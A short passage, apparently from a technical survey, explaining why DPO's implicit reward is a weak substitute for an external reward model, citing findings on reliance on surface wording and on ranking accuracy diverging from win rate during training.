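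The implicit reward is also a weak substitute for an outside judge. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it relies more on superficial wording than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data does, and generalises worse to new kinds of responses. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs is also weak evidence of how good a model's own answers are. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but win rate later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.
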